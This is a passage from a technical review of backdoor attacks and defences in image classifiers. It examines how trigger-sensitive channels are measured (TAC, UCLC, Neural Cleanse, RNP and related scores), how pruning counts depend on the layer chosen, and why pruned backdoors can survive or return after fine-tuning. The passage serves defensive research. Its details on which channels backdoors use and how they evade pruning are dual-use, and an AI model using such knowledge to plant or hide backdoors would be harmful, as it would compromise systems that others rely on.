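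The pruning results are the best evidence that high-TAC channels carry common attacks and that the model largely doesn't need them to classify clean inputs. But the plots have the TAC threshold on the horizontal axis, so they don't show how many channels were removed. A threshold of 4 might remove three channels in one model and sixty in another. Counting the channels above each threshold would be enough to turn the plots into curves of attack success against k, the number of channels removed. The researchers also identified suitable thresholds by looking at the attack success rate, so the results show that a good cutoff exists for each attack, but not that it can be found from the TAC values alone.

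Grond, their own attack, behaved differently. Pruning its high-TAC channels lowered clean accuracy, and they conclude that its backdoor channels are hard to separate from ordinary ones. This result is better evidence than a flat TAC curve for their claim that Grond spreads the backdoor over many channels. But the same result could also occur if the backdoor relied on a few channels that the network needs for ordinary recognition.

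Iwahana and colleagues come close to a test with a stated count, although they used an estimate of TAC instead of the true values. Their estimate is the smallest shift in the penultimate layer that sends every clean image to the target class, and it correlates strongly with TAC. They pruned 20% of the units in ResNet-18, or about 102 of 512. In a second version, they also fine-tuned the pruned network, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of clean images. These are the attack success rates, which were all at least 97% before pruning:

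| Attack | CIFAR-10, pruned | CIFAR-10, pruned and fine-tuned | GTSRB, pruned | GTSRB, pruned and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 37.7% | 100% | 0.3% | 98.8% |
| Trojan | 69.9% | 97.9% | 45.7% | 99.2% |
| Blend | 43.6% | 41.6% | 56.1% | 81.1% |
| WaNet | 37.0% | 20.2% | 70.0% | 47.0% |
| Input-aware | 0.3% | 1.5% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| LIRA (a learned, nearly invisible trigger) | 87.6% | 26.0% | 6.5% | 14.0% |

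After pruning alone, the average is 46% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on GTSRB. Pruning 102 units almost eliminated the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 but left LIRA mostly intact, so no single percentage describes how many units an attack needs. Where the attack survived, the cause could be redundancy or errors in the TAC estimate. Pruning 20% of units by true TAC would show which.

More surprisingly, fine-tuning on clean images restored the BadNets attack on GTSRB, raising its success rate from 0.3% after pruning to 98.8%. Those images contained no trigger, so the network cannot have relearned the attack from them. Earlier layers must still have passed on a signal from the trigger, and retraining apparently reconnected that signal to the target class, through the remaining units or through pruned ones if training could revive them. A pruning count is therefore the number of units the attack needs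 with the current weights, not the number a defender must remove to eliminate the backdoor permanently.

### What a count has to specify

"Five channels carry the trigger" could mean that five channels are enough to produce the attack or that removing five stops it. In the traffic-sign network, the counts for these two meanings differ by a factor of thirty. A count is usable only if the test is specified, including the score used to rank the channels and the value that replaces a unit's output.

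The test also needs two thresholds, one for the attack success rate and one for the loss of clean accuracy. Without a limit on lost accuracy, pruning an entire layer would count as success. Clean accuracy collapses anyway in a keep-only test, so the second threshold should instead apply to the share of clean images that the masked network assigns to the target class.

The pruned unit needs a definition because pruning a filter does not always remove the channel's output. In the last block of ResNet-18, setting a filter's weights to zero leaves the shortcut in place, so a trigger signal can still reach the classifier through it. Zeroing the channel after the shortcut is added blocks both the filter's output and the shortcut, so it may stop the attack with fewer removals.

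Finally, a count applies to only one layer, and the share it represents depends on that layer's width. Five units are about 1% of a 512-unit layer but about 8% of a 64-unit layer. Counts from successive layers cannot be added together, because the same signal passes through each layer in turn.

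## How the choice of layer changes the count

In the Neural Cleanse experiments, 1% of the penultimate layer's units was enough for the attack to work, but stopping it required pruning up to 30% of the units in that layer. Wang and colleagues also pruned the last convolutional layer of the same networks, where removing a much smaller share stopped the attack.

### One step back in Neural Cleanse

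Pruning at most 8% of the last convolutional layer reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all four networks trained on poisoned data and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. Pruning the penultimate layer had lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points on the traffic signs and 16 points on YouTube Face.

The published architectures turn these shares into counts, assuming that a neuron in a convolutional layer means a whole channel:

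| Network | Units in penultimate layer | Units pruned there | Channels in last convolutional layer | Channels pruned there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 512 | 51 to 154 | 32 | at most 2 |
| GTSRB | 512 | about 154 | 128 | at most 10 |
| YouTube Face | 160 | – | 80 | at most 6 |
| PubFig | 4,096 | 410 to 1,229 | 512 | at most 40 |

On GTSRB, ten channels in one layer thus correspond to about 154 units in the next. Such a difference can arise because each of the 512 units computes a weighted sum over all 128 channels, so a single channel that responds to the trigger shifts all 512 sums. Suppose the trigger raises one cell of one channel by 10, and the weights from that cell to the units are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2. The units then shift by between −2 and 2 before ReLU, and the participation ratio of their gaps is 384, although one channel caused every shift. Pruning that channel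 undoes all the shifts at once, whereas pruning the units has to continue until the remaining ones no longer favour the target class enough for the network to predict it.

The count can also fall in deeper layers. Four channels might each respond to one side of a white square and feed a single channel in the next layer that responds only when all four are active.

YouTube Face is an unusual case. Wang and colleagues attribute its large loss of accuracy to the small size of the penultimate layer, which has only 160 units. Small size cannot be the whole explanation, because the last convolutional layer has only 80 channels and pruning it barely reduced accuracy.

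The network's wiring suggests another explanation. Its penultimate layer adds an input from the last convolutional layer to one that bypasses that layer and comes directly from the layer before it. Pruning a few channels of the last convolutional layer leaves the bypass intact, so information about the face can still get through, which may be why accuracy held up. The trigger's signal could use the same bypass, but the attack failed, so the bypass alone evidently did not carry enough of that signal.

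Wang and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of the PubFig model fixed during training, so no filter in those layers can have learned the trigger. A large activation gap there would be an ordinary response to a white square. These layers would have been a useful control, but the experiment did not use them as one.

Wang and colleagues tried several layers and reported the 8% figure for the one that worked best. They list the need for such trials as a limitation of pruning.

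### Outlying channels in some layers only

Zheng and colleagues plotted the TAC of each channel against its UCLC for every layer of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. In some layers but not others, a few channels had extremely high TAC and lay far from the rest. Measuring a single layer of this model could therefore have produced either a steep curve or a fairly even one.

A layer without outlier channels must still pass on the trigger's effect, unless a shortcut connection bypasses the layer. The effect may be spread over many channels, or carried by channels that change little but have large weights to the next layer. A lack of outliers is therefore not evidence that the layer is irrelevant to the attack.

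Zheng and colleagues pruned channels with high UCLC throughout the network. When the attack fails after this pruning, the result supports a general link between sensitive channels and the backdoor but does not locate the backdoor in any particular layer. Pruning one layer at a time would show which layers' outliers the attack needs.

The cutoff for UCLC is set separately for each layer because all channels in a layer share a factor that accumulates over the earlier layers, so a value in layer 3 cannot be compared with one in layer 15. This reason also applies to other scores.

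### Map size and layer width

TAC has a similar problem because the L2 norm grows with the number of cells in a map. In the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the maps shrink from stage to stage while the layers get wider:

| Stage | Channels per layer | Map size | Norm if every cell changes by 1 | Five channels as a share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 32 × 32 | 32 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 128 | 16 × 16 | 16 | 3.9% |
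| 3 | 256 | 8 × 8 | 8 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 512 | 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.0% |

The same change per cell gives a TAC eight times higher in the first stage than in the last. In a single list of all 4,800 channels sorted by TAC, early channels could fill the top places for this reason alone. Rankings, top-k shares and participation ratios computed within a layer are unaffected, because all maps in a layer have the same size.

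Dividing by √n, the square root of the number of cells, corrects for map size only if the trigger changes the whole map. Blend roughly does this, but a small patch does not. A 3-by-3 patch in the corner of the image can affect only a 4-by-4 block of cells in the first convolutional layer. If those 16 cells each change by 1, the norm is 4, the same as for a last-stage channel whose 16 cells all change by 1. After division by √n, the early channel scores 0.125 and the late one scores 1. The early channel responds just as strongly in the cells the patch can affect, but it scores eight times lower because the patch can't affect most of its map.

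For a patch trigger, the largest absolute change in a map is a fairer basis for comparing layers, but it still depends on each channel's scale. Dividing it by the channel's clean standard deviation removes that dependence, though the earlier reservations about nearly silent channels still apply.

Because the stages differ in width, a rule such as "the top 1%" would select five channels in the last stage and none in the first.

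### What the shortcuts carry forward

In a network without shortcuts, a filter's response reaches later layers only through their filters. In ResNet-18, the shortcut in the second block of each stage also adds the first block's output to the second block's result channel by channel, so channel 17 of the first block is added to channel 17 of the second.

Suppose the trigger raises channel 17 of the first block from 0 to 10, and the corresponding filter in the second block does not react. Channel 17 still has a gap of 10 at the output of the second block, so counting responsive channels in both blocks would count the same response twice. If the second block's filter instead lowers the channel by 10 whenever the trigger is present, the filter's own output has a gap of 10, but the sum at the block's output has a gap of 0 because the filter has cancelled the earlier response.

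The filter's output is what this layer adds, while the block's output is what the next layer receives. Zheng and colleagues define their formula for a plain chain of layers, so their pre-activations leave out the shortcut's contribution. Tajalli and colleagues use post-ReLU values, which include that contribution in the last block of ResNet-18. Two studies that both name "the final convolutional layer" may therefore count different things.

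### Channels that detect the trigger and channels that signal the target class

Activation gaps in late layers are hard to interpret, and rescaling cannot fix this. Suppose the target class is aeroplane. When a triggered picture of a dog reaches the classifier, its 512 values must favour aeroplane over dog. The paired experiment therefore shows a gap in channels that respond to any aeroplane and in channels that respond to dogs and are now less active, as well as in any that respond to the trigger itself.

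Clean pictures of the target class can separate these cases. For each channel, let c be its average activation on clean dog pictures, s its average on the same pictures with the trigger, and t its average on clean aeroplane pictures. The ratio (t − c) / (s − c) is near 0 for a channel that only the trigger changes, and near 1 for a channel that the trigger moves to about its level on real aeroplanes.

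| Channel | Clean dogs (c) | Triggered dogs (s) | Clean aeroplanes (t) | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0.5 |

Ranking by gap gives four responsive channels of similar importance, but only channel 1 looks like a trigger detector. Channel 2 signals aeroplanes, channel 3 signals dogs, and channel 4 responds partly to the trigger and partly to aeroplanes. The ratio does not identify which channels the attack needs, since the attack may depend on channels 2 and 3 as much as on channel 1. The ratio is also unreliable for channels with a small gap, because its denominator is close to zero.

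The TAC formulas compare triggered images only with their own clean copies. Two other studies used clean target-class images, but neither ranked channels by activation gap.

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) compared whole layers in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*. For each layer, they averaged the activations of a tenth of the clean test images from the target class. They then measured the cosine similarity to that average for clean target-class images and for triggered images that the model assigned to the target class. They tested six attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with two architectures.

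The difference between triggered images and real images of the target class grew with depth up to a layer in the second half of the network, then shrank as the triggered images moved towards the target class. In a MobileNetV2 (a compact convolutional network) trained on GTSRB with BadNets, the two groups were similar in the last layer before the classifier. Comparing triggered images with their own clean copies could still give a large gap in that layer, because the triggered images have moved far from those copies. The layer that best distinguishes triggered images from real members of the target class is therefore not necessarily the one where the trigger changes an image's representation most.

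Jebreel and colleagues built a detector on this finding. From the second half of the network, it selects the layer where the similarity of clean target-class images to their average increases most from the previous layer. It then checks incoming images at that layer and the two before it. On GTSRB it caught all triggered images under all six attacks, with false alarms on 5.9% of clean ones. Activation clustering, an older method that uses the penultimate layer, caught 96.9% on CIFAR-10 but only 24.7% on GTSRB. The methods differ in more than the layer, so we can't attribute the whole difference to that choice. Still, we would expect activation clustering to fail on GTSRB if the triggered images had come to resemble the target class by the penultimate layer.

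*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to providing a control for individual channels. Its method is designed to distinguish implanted backdoors from natural ones, where a small piece of a real object, such as a bird's beak, is enough to change a clean model's prediction. It searches the second-to-last convolutional layer for the smallest set of channels whose feature maps, when swapped between two groups of images, also swap the predictions. The search runs once between the two classes involved and once between images with and without the trigger.

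In one backdoored model, the channels the trigger relied on had little overlap with those that normally separate the two classes. In a clean model that distinguished two similar road signs, the "trigger" resembled the symbol on the target sign, and the two sets of channels overlapped heavily.

Simply comparing activations failed on the same two models. The L2 distance between the average activation maps of triggered images and clean target-class images was 0.59 in the backdoored model and 0.74 in the clean one. The clean model should have had the smaller distance, because its trigger was made of the target class's own features. The comparison probably failed because the distance counts every channel, including those that do not affect the prediction. The ratio in the table above has the same weakness and would need output weights or a swapping test alongside it.

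EX-RAY shows that a backdoor can use channels other than those that ordinarily separate two classes. Because it selects channels by their effect on the prediction and uses reverse-engineered triggers, it does not measure what share of the highest-TAC channels are outside the ordinary class boundary.

### The case for the penultimate layer

Iwahana and colleagues measure TAC in the penultimate layer because the effects of backdoor channels accumulate there, though the channels themselves may appear anywhere in the network. No shortcut bypasses this layer in ResNet-18. It is the right layer for counting how many values carry the attack's effect into the decision.

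The penultimate layer may be the wrong place to count the filters that recognize the trigger. By that layer, the network has already turned a white square into evidence for aeroplanes, and a large activation difference may be a consequence of that step.

The method of Iwahana and colleagues gives this objection some support. It approximates TAC with the smallest activation shift that makes the classifier assign every clean image to the target class, calculated only from clean activations and the classifier's weights. This shift is always a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's weights and those of the other classes, so a channel with equal weights to all ten classes gets a shift of zero, however strongly it responds to the trigger. The shift still closely resembles the true TAC, so much of the TAC pattern in this layer appears to follow from the shift required for the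 classifier to output the target class.

The penultimate layer could still contain trigger detectors. Poisoned training also shapes the classifier, and it may have given a detector a large weight to the target class. Such a channel would stand out in both the true TAC and the calculated shift.

Researchers could use the paired images to measure how much of the penultimate layer's response comes from a few earlier channels. They would run the network on a triggered image, reset the five highest-ranked channels of an earlier layer to their values on the clean copy, and measure the penultimate gaps again. If the gaps nearly vanished, those five channels would account for most of them. In ResNet-18, the reset should come after the shortcut is added, because otherwise the signal could bypass the reset through the shortcut. Repeating this for each layer would show where the fewest channels control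 the response.

### A backdoor with one channel in each layer

DFBA, the attack that edits a finished model, provides a test with a known answer. The attacker uses one channel in each layer, so the correct count is one wherever anyone measures. Yet the attack looks extreme or unremarkable in the October 2026 study by Tajalli and colleagues, depending on the score. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the scores compare as follows with the highest value among the 18 models backdoored by other attacks:

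| Score | Where and how it is taken | DFBA | Highest other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | Largest value in the final convolutional layer | 413 | 14.3 (WaNet) |
| UCLC | Largest value in any layer | 17.8 | 10.7 (Adap-Patch) |
| TUP | Average over the final convolutional layer | 10.2 | 23.1 (BadNets) |

DFBA's TAC is 29 times that of the next-highest model, but four other models have a higher TAC-UCLC product (TUP). DFBA's average TUP is 10.6 on CIFAR-100, 3.9 on Tiny-ImageNet and 13.5 on Imagenette, and between three and ten of the 18 other models score higher on each of these datasets.

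Tajalli and colleagues suggest that the average may dilute the decisive channel's value, or that this channel may lie outside the layer they analysed. The second explanation cannot account for the contrast between TAC and TUP, because the TAC of 413 comes from the same final layer. An average TUP of 10.2 over 512 channels means a total of about 5,200. If the other 511 channels averaged 2, the edited channel would have a TUP of about 4,200. Reporting the largest TUP alongside the average would reveal such a value.

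TAC also depends on the architecture. In VGG16, an older network without shortcuts, DFBA's highest TAC on CIFAR-10 is only 5.67, about four times that of Narcissus. In ResNet-18, it is 66 times that of Narcissus. DFBA succeeds on every triggered image in both networks, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how well the backdoor works.

The participation ratio is not exactly one either, because it depends on the layer's width. In the earlier example, where every other channel had a TAC of 1, the ratio was 5 for DFBA's layer of 512 channels. It would be 1.3 in a layer of 64 channels.

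## How well the ranking can be estimated without the attacker's trigger

Without the attacker's trigger, a defender has to estimate the ranking from a reconstructed trigger, from the weights, or from a calculation of which internal changes would produce the attack. Researchers can check these estimates against the true activation differences in models they have backdoored themselves.

### Reconstructing the trigger

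Neural Cleanse, a defence by Wang and colleagues, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network classify images as the target class. In their six networks, the reconstructed triggers succeeded on more than 97.5% of images, slightly more often than the original triggers. Two triggers can succeed equally often by activating different units, so Wang and colleagues also compared the 1% of penultimate-layer units with the largest activation difference between triggered and clean inputs under each trigger. They calculated the intersection over union, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of equal size share a fraction f of their units, this ratio is f / (2 − f).

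| Network | Trigger | Intersection over union | Approximate share of units in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White square | 0.807 | 89% |
| GTSRB | White square | 0.892 | 94% |
| YouTube Face | White square | 0.583 | 74% |
| PubFig | White square | 0.775 | 87% |
| Trojan Square | Designed to excite chosen neurons | 0.104 | 19% |
| Trojan Watermark | Designed to excite chosen neurons | 0.117 | 21% |

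These ratios are probably averages. In the traffic-sign network (GTSRB), the top 1% is five units, and two sets of five can only have a ratio of 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1. A value of 0.892 must come from several comparisons or from larger sets.

For the white squares, the search found a similar patch in the same place, with a few pixels missing or off-colour. In the Trojan models, it found a pattern in a different part of the image, at least ten times smaller than the original. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Trojan attack affects more neurons than the attacker intended, so many different patterns can set off the backdoor. The search finds the smallest of them.

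An overlap of a fifth is far more than the roughly 1% expected between two random sets, but it was not enough for pruning. Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the units in Trojan Square, following the ranking from the reconstructed trigger. The success rate fell to 10.1% for the reconstructed trigger but was still 87.3% for the attacker's. A defender, who can test only the reconstructed trigger, would have concluded that the backdoor was mostly gone.

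The same units were more useful for recognizing triggered images. Wang and colleagues flagged an image if the 1% of units ranked highest using the reconstructed trigger were unusually active on it. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, they missed fewer than 1.63% of the images with the attacker's trigger in the four white-square networks, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

A model can also have several triggers. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier to respond to any of nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class. One run of the search found only one. Convolutional channels might respond to all nine, because the same filter slides across the whole image, but a ranking of later units could miss units that respond to the other eight.

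### Ranking channels by their weights

UCLC, the bound that Zheng and colleagues calculate from the weights, requires no images at all. It is based on the Lipschitz constant of a function, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A linear layer with weights W can stretch a change by at most σ(W), its spectral norm, and ReLU cannot stretch it at all. For channel k of layer l, multiplying the limits of the successive layers gives

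‖change in channel k‖ ≤ ‖wₖ‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁) · ‖change in the image‖,

where wₖ stands for the channel's own incoming weights. UCLC is the right-hand side without the last factor. Within a layer only wₖ differs, so Zheng and colleagues rank the channels by its size alone.

The average of the left-hand side over images is TAC. A high bound is therefore necessary for a high TAC, but not sufficient. Suppose the trigger changes the two channels of the previous layer by 2 and 0. A channel with incoming weights of 3 and 0 changes by 6, while one with larger weights, 0 and 5, does not change.

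Published UCLC values are not always true bounds. For DFBA on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues report a highest UCLC of 17.8 and a trigger that changes the image by 2.99 in the L2 norm. If 17.8 were a true bound, TAC could be at most 53, or about 270 if rescaling the pixels before they enter the network made the change five times larger. The measured TAC is 413. The reported UCLC probably leaves out the shared σ terms, which would not change the ranking of channels within a layer.

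The evidence that UCLC tracks TAC is the scatter plot mentioned earlier, which covers a single BadNets model. Zheng and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. Most of the outlying channels also had unusually high UCLC, and a few such points can produce a strong correlation even if the two scores order the remaining channels quite differently. Calculated from Tajalli and colleagues' results for 19 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation between a model's highest UCLC and its highest TAC is 0.53. This compares models, so it does not test whether the two scores order the channels within a layer similarly.

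*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) gives a reason to expect some agreement. Li and colleagues removed single filters from backdoored ResNet-18 models and recorded how much the loss rose on clean and on triggered images. Among filters that mattered equally for clean images, most backdoor filters had larger weights. They argue that these filters carry extra weights for the trigger. However, a penalty on large weights did not fully remove attacks such as DFST and LIRA, whose backdoor filters may have small weights.

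### Three results for the same pruning method

With their cutoff of three standard deviations, Zheng and colleagues lowered the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.67 points. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, and Iwahana and colleagues (2025) later ran the method on their own models. The table gives the attack success rates after pruning for the five attacks that all three groups tested, each at a 10% poisoning rate.

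| Attack | Zheng and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.4% | 33.1% | 77.5% |
| Trojan | 2.1% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Blend | 1.9% | 30.5% | 99.7% |
| WaNet | 0.6% | 100% | 78.4% |
| Input-aware | 9.9% | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Average of these five | 3.2% | 34.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of all attacks tested | 2.8% | 29.3% | 78.0% |

The differences are just as large for the five attacks in common, so the choice of attacks does not explain them. But the triggers and training differed. For BadNets, Zheng and colleagues used a 3-by-3 patch as the trigger, while Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of a sunflower. Iwahana and colleagues also trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 150. Lin and colleagues used PreAct-ResNet-18, which normalizes before each convolution instead of after it. They suggest that the method failed because it calculates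 the bound only for a convolution followed by batch normalization.

Pruning destroyed the WaNet classifier, lowering its clean accuracy from 93.4% to 10.2%, about what a network would score on CIFAR-10 by assigning every image to one class. The 100% attack success rate for WaNet therefore does not show that the backdoor survived. The average success rate over the other five attacks in this rerun is 15.2%. Among these, pruning lowered LIRA's success rate to 3.9%, so small weights did not protect it here, though clean accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

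Pruning results test a ranking only indirectly, because they also depend on the cutoff. Zheng and colleagues found that the best cutoff for VGG-16 was about nine standard deviations instead of three.

### TAC coverage

Lin and colleagues compared rankings directly. They treated the order by TAC as the truth and measured how many of its top channels another score also selects:

TAC coverage at k = (number of channels in both top-k lists) / k.

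If m channels are ranked at random, the top k have an expected coverage of k/m, and every ranking reaches 100% when k equals m. Coverage is therefore most informative at small k. For the top 5 of 512 channels, 50% coverage would be far above the roughly 1% expected by chance, but for the top 256 it would be no better than chance.

Lin and colleagues base their score on unlearning, which is training in reverse. They adjust the backdoored model's weights to increase the loss on clean images until accuracy falls to about 10%. A channel's neuron weight change (NWC) is the sum of the absolute changes in its weights. Across models backdoored with four different attacks, the channels with the highest NWC were largely the same whether they unlearned clean or triggered images. They infer that the network loses its clean accuracy mainly by strengthening channels that respond to the trigger, which then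 outweigh the others.

Lin and colleagues found that NWC had higher coverage at every k than four other scores. Two of these were average activity on clean images and UCLC. The other two came from methods that learn which channels to switch off, Wu and Wang's method and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP). RNP makes the network unlearn the clean images, then looks for channels that restore accuracy when switched off.

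Iwahana and colleagues ran a similar comparison in the penultimate layer on three datasets and named RNP, not NWC, as the most stable of the earlier scores. RNP had high coverage at small k on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but low coverage on Tiny-ImageNet. Their own estimate had high coverage at small k on all three.

Each group's score thus came first in that group's comparison. The groups also defined TAC differently. Lin and colleagues took their definition from Zheng and colleagues, while Iwahana and colleagues used the signed mean change, so a score could do well in one comparison and poorly in the other even if neither contained an error.

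### The smallest shift that sends every image to one class

Iwahana and colleagues estimate TAC by asking what change in the penultimate layer would be enough for the attack. Let zᵢ be the layer's values for clean image i, and wₜ and wⱼ the classifier's weights for the target class t and another class j. They look for the shift s with the smallest L2 norm such that

(wₜ − wⱼ) · (zᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

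This condition means that the target class scores at least as high as every rival on every shifted image. It leaves out the classifier's additive constants, so it is exact only if these are equal. With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images and nine rivals, there are 22,500 conditions, but only nine matter, because each rival needs to be checked only on the image where it leads the target class by the most.

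The defender does not know the target class, so the calculation has to cover every class. Poisoned training moves the boundary of the target class closer to the other images, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. Iwahana and colleagues standardize the shift lengths across classes and look for a low outlier. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 under all six attacks, close to the lowest possible value of −3 for ten classes. The next-lowest class never scored below −0.55. The method picked the right class in all 18 backdoored models across the three datasets.

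With only two classes, the solution is simple. If d is the vector of weight differences between the target and its rival, and the rival leads by at most L points on any clean image, then

s = L · d / ‖d‖².

Suppose three channels have weight differences of 3, 4 and 0, and the rival's largest lead is 10. The estimated shift is 1.2, 1.6 and 0, which adds exactly 10 points to the target class. Suppose the real trigger instead raises the channels by 4, 0 and 6. This adds 12 points, so the attack succeeds. The order by true gap is channel 3, channel 1, channel 2, which is the reverse of the estimated order. The estimate correctly excludes channel 3 as a cause of the attack, because that channel does not affect the score, but it ranks channel 2 first even though the trigger does not change that channel.

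Rescaling a channel also moves the estimate in the opposite direction to the true gap. If we double the first channel's activations and halve its weights, its true gap doubles from 4 to 8, but its estimated shift falls from 1.2 to 0.82. How well the estimate agrees with TAC therefore depends on whether training has given the channels similar scales. The strong correlation that Iwahana and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 suggests that training often does this.

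A trigger that barely alters the image does not necessarily cause a small change in the penultimate layer, although they justify looking for the smallest shift by arguing that it must. Tajalli and colleagues found that the DFBA and BadNets triggers alter CIFAR-10 images by almost the same amount (2.99 and 2.84 in the L2 norm), but DFBA's highest TAC is about a hundred times larger.

### Why pruning by the estimate left attacks working

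Pruning 20% of the units by this estimate left an average attack success rate of 46% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet the average was 17%, but this combines rates of almost zero for four attacks with 33% for Blend and 68% for LIRA. Iwahana and colleagues used the same 20% setting for Fine-Pruning and did not tune it to their own score. Either the estimate selected the wrong units, or the attacks used more units than the pruning removed.

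The two-class formula suggests that the second explanation could be enough by itself. Each channel contributes L · dₖ² / ‖d‖² to the target's gain. If the weight differences followed a bell curve around zero, the top 20% of channels by absolute size would supply about 65% of the gain, and the remaining 410 channels of a 512-channel layer the other 35%. A trigger that shifts the scores by much more than the minimum could still succeed with that 35%.

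When Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues pruned channels by true TAC, they found a cutoff that stopped ten common attacks, which points to errors in the estimate. But they may have removed more than 20% of the channels.

Results from the defence that Iwahana and colleagues recommend appear to support the estimate. They retrain the network, rather than pruning it, to label clean images correctly even after the shift. This reduced the average attack success rate to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, as one would expect if the shift as a whole resembles the trigger's effect.

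A control experiment weakens that argument. When Iwahana and colleagues used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step, the rates still fell to 4.7% and 3.9%. They suggest that the random choice sometimes hit the target class, but with Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes, that would happen in only one step out of 200. Much of the benefit probably comes from retraining against shifts in general, so the defence's success is weak evidence that the estimate ranks the right units first.

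### High coverage and surviving attacks

Coverage in one layer may reveal little about an attack, and for RNP it did not predict where the attack would fail. On CIFAR-10, where RNP had high TAC coverage at small k, the average attack success rate after pruning was still 62.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, where its coverage was low, the rate was 11.2%, though pruning also lowered clean accuracy by 8.4 points. The comparison is imperfect because RNP prunes throughout the network, while Iwahana and colleagues measured coverage only in the penultimate layer and used a different pruning threshold for each dataset.

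TAC itself is part of the problem, because a channel with a high TAC does not necessarily influence the prediction. In the eight-channel layer discussed earlier, channels 1 and 2 have the largest gaps, but channels 2 and 3 supply most of the target class's gain. At k = 2, a score that selects channels 2 and 3 therefore has a coverage of only 50%, while one that selects channels 1 and 2 has 100%. Rescaling changes the TAC order, so it can also change the coverage of every other score.

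The loss changes that Li and colleagues measured are an alternative standard that does not depend on a channel's scale, but they can miss redundant filters because the filters were removed one at a time. A researcher could instead prune equal numbers of channels chosen by each score, by true TAC and at random, then compare the attack success rates. A score that stopped the attack with fewer channels pruned than true TAC required would be the better guide to the backdoor, even if its coverage were low.
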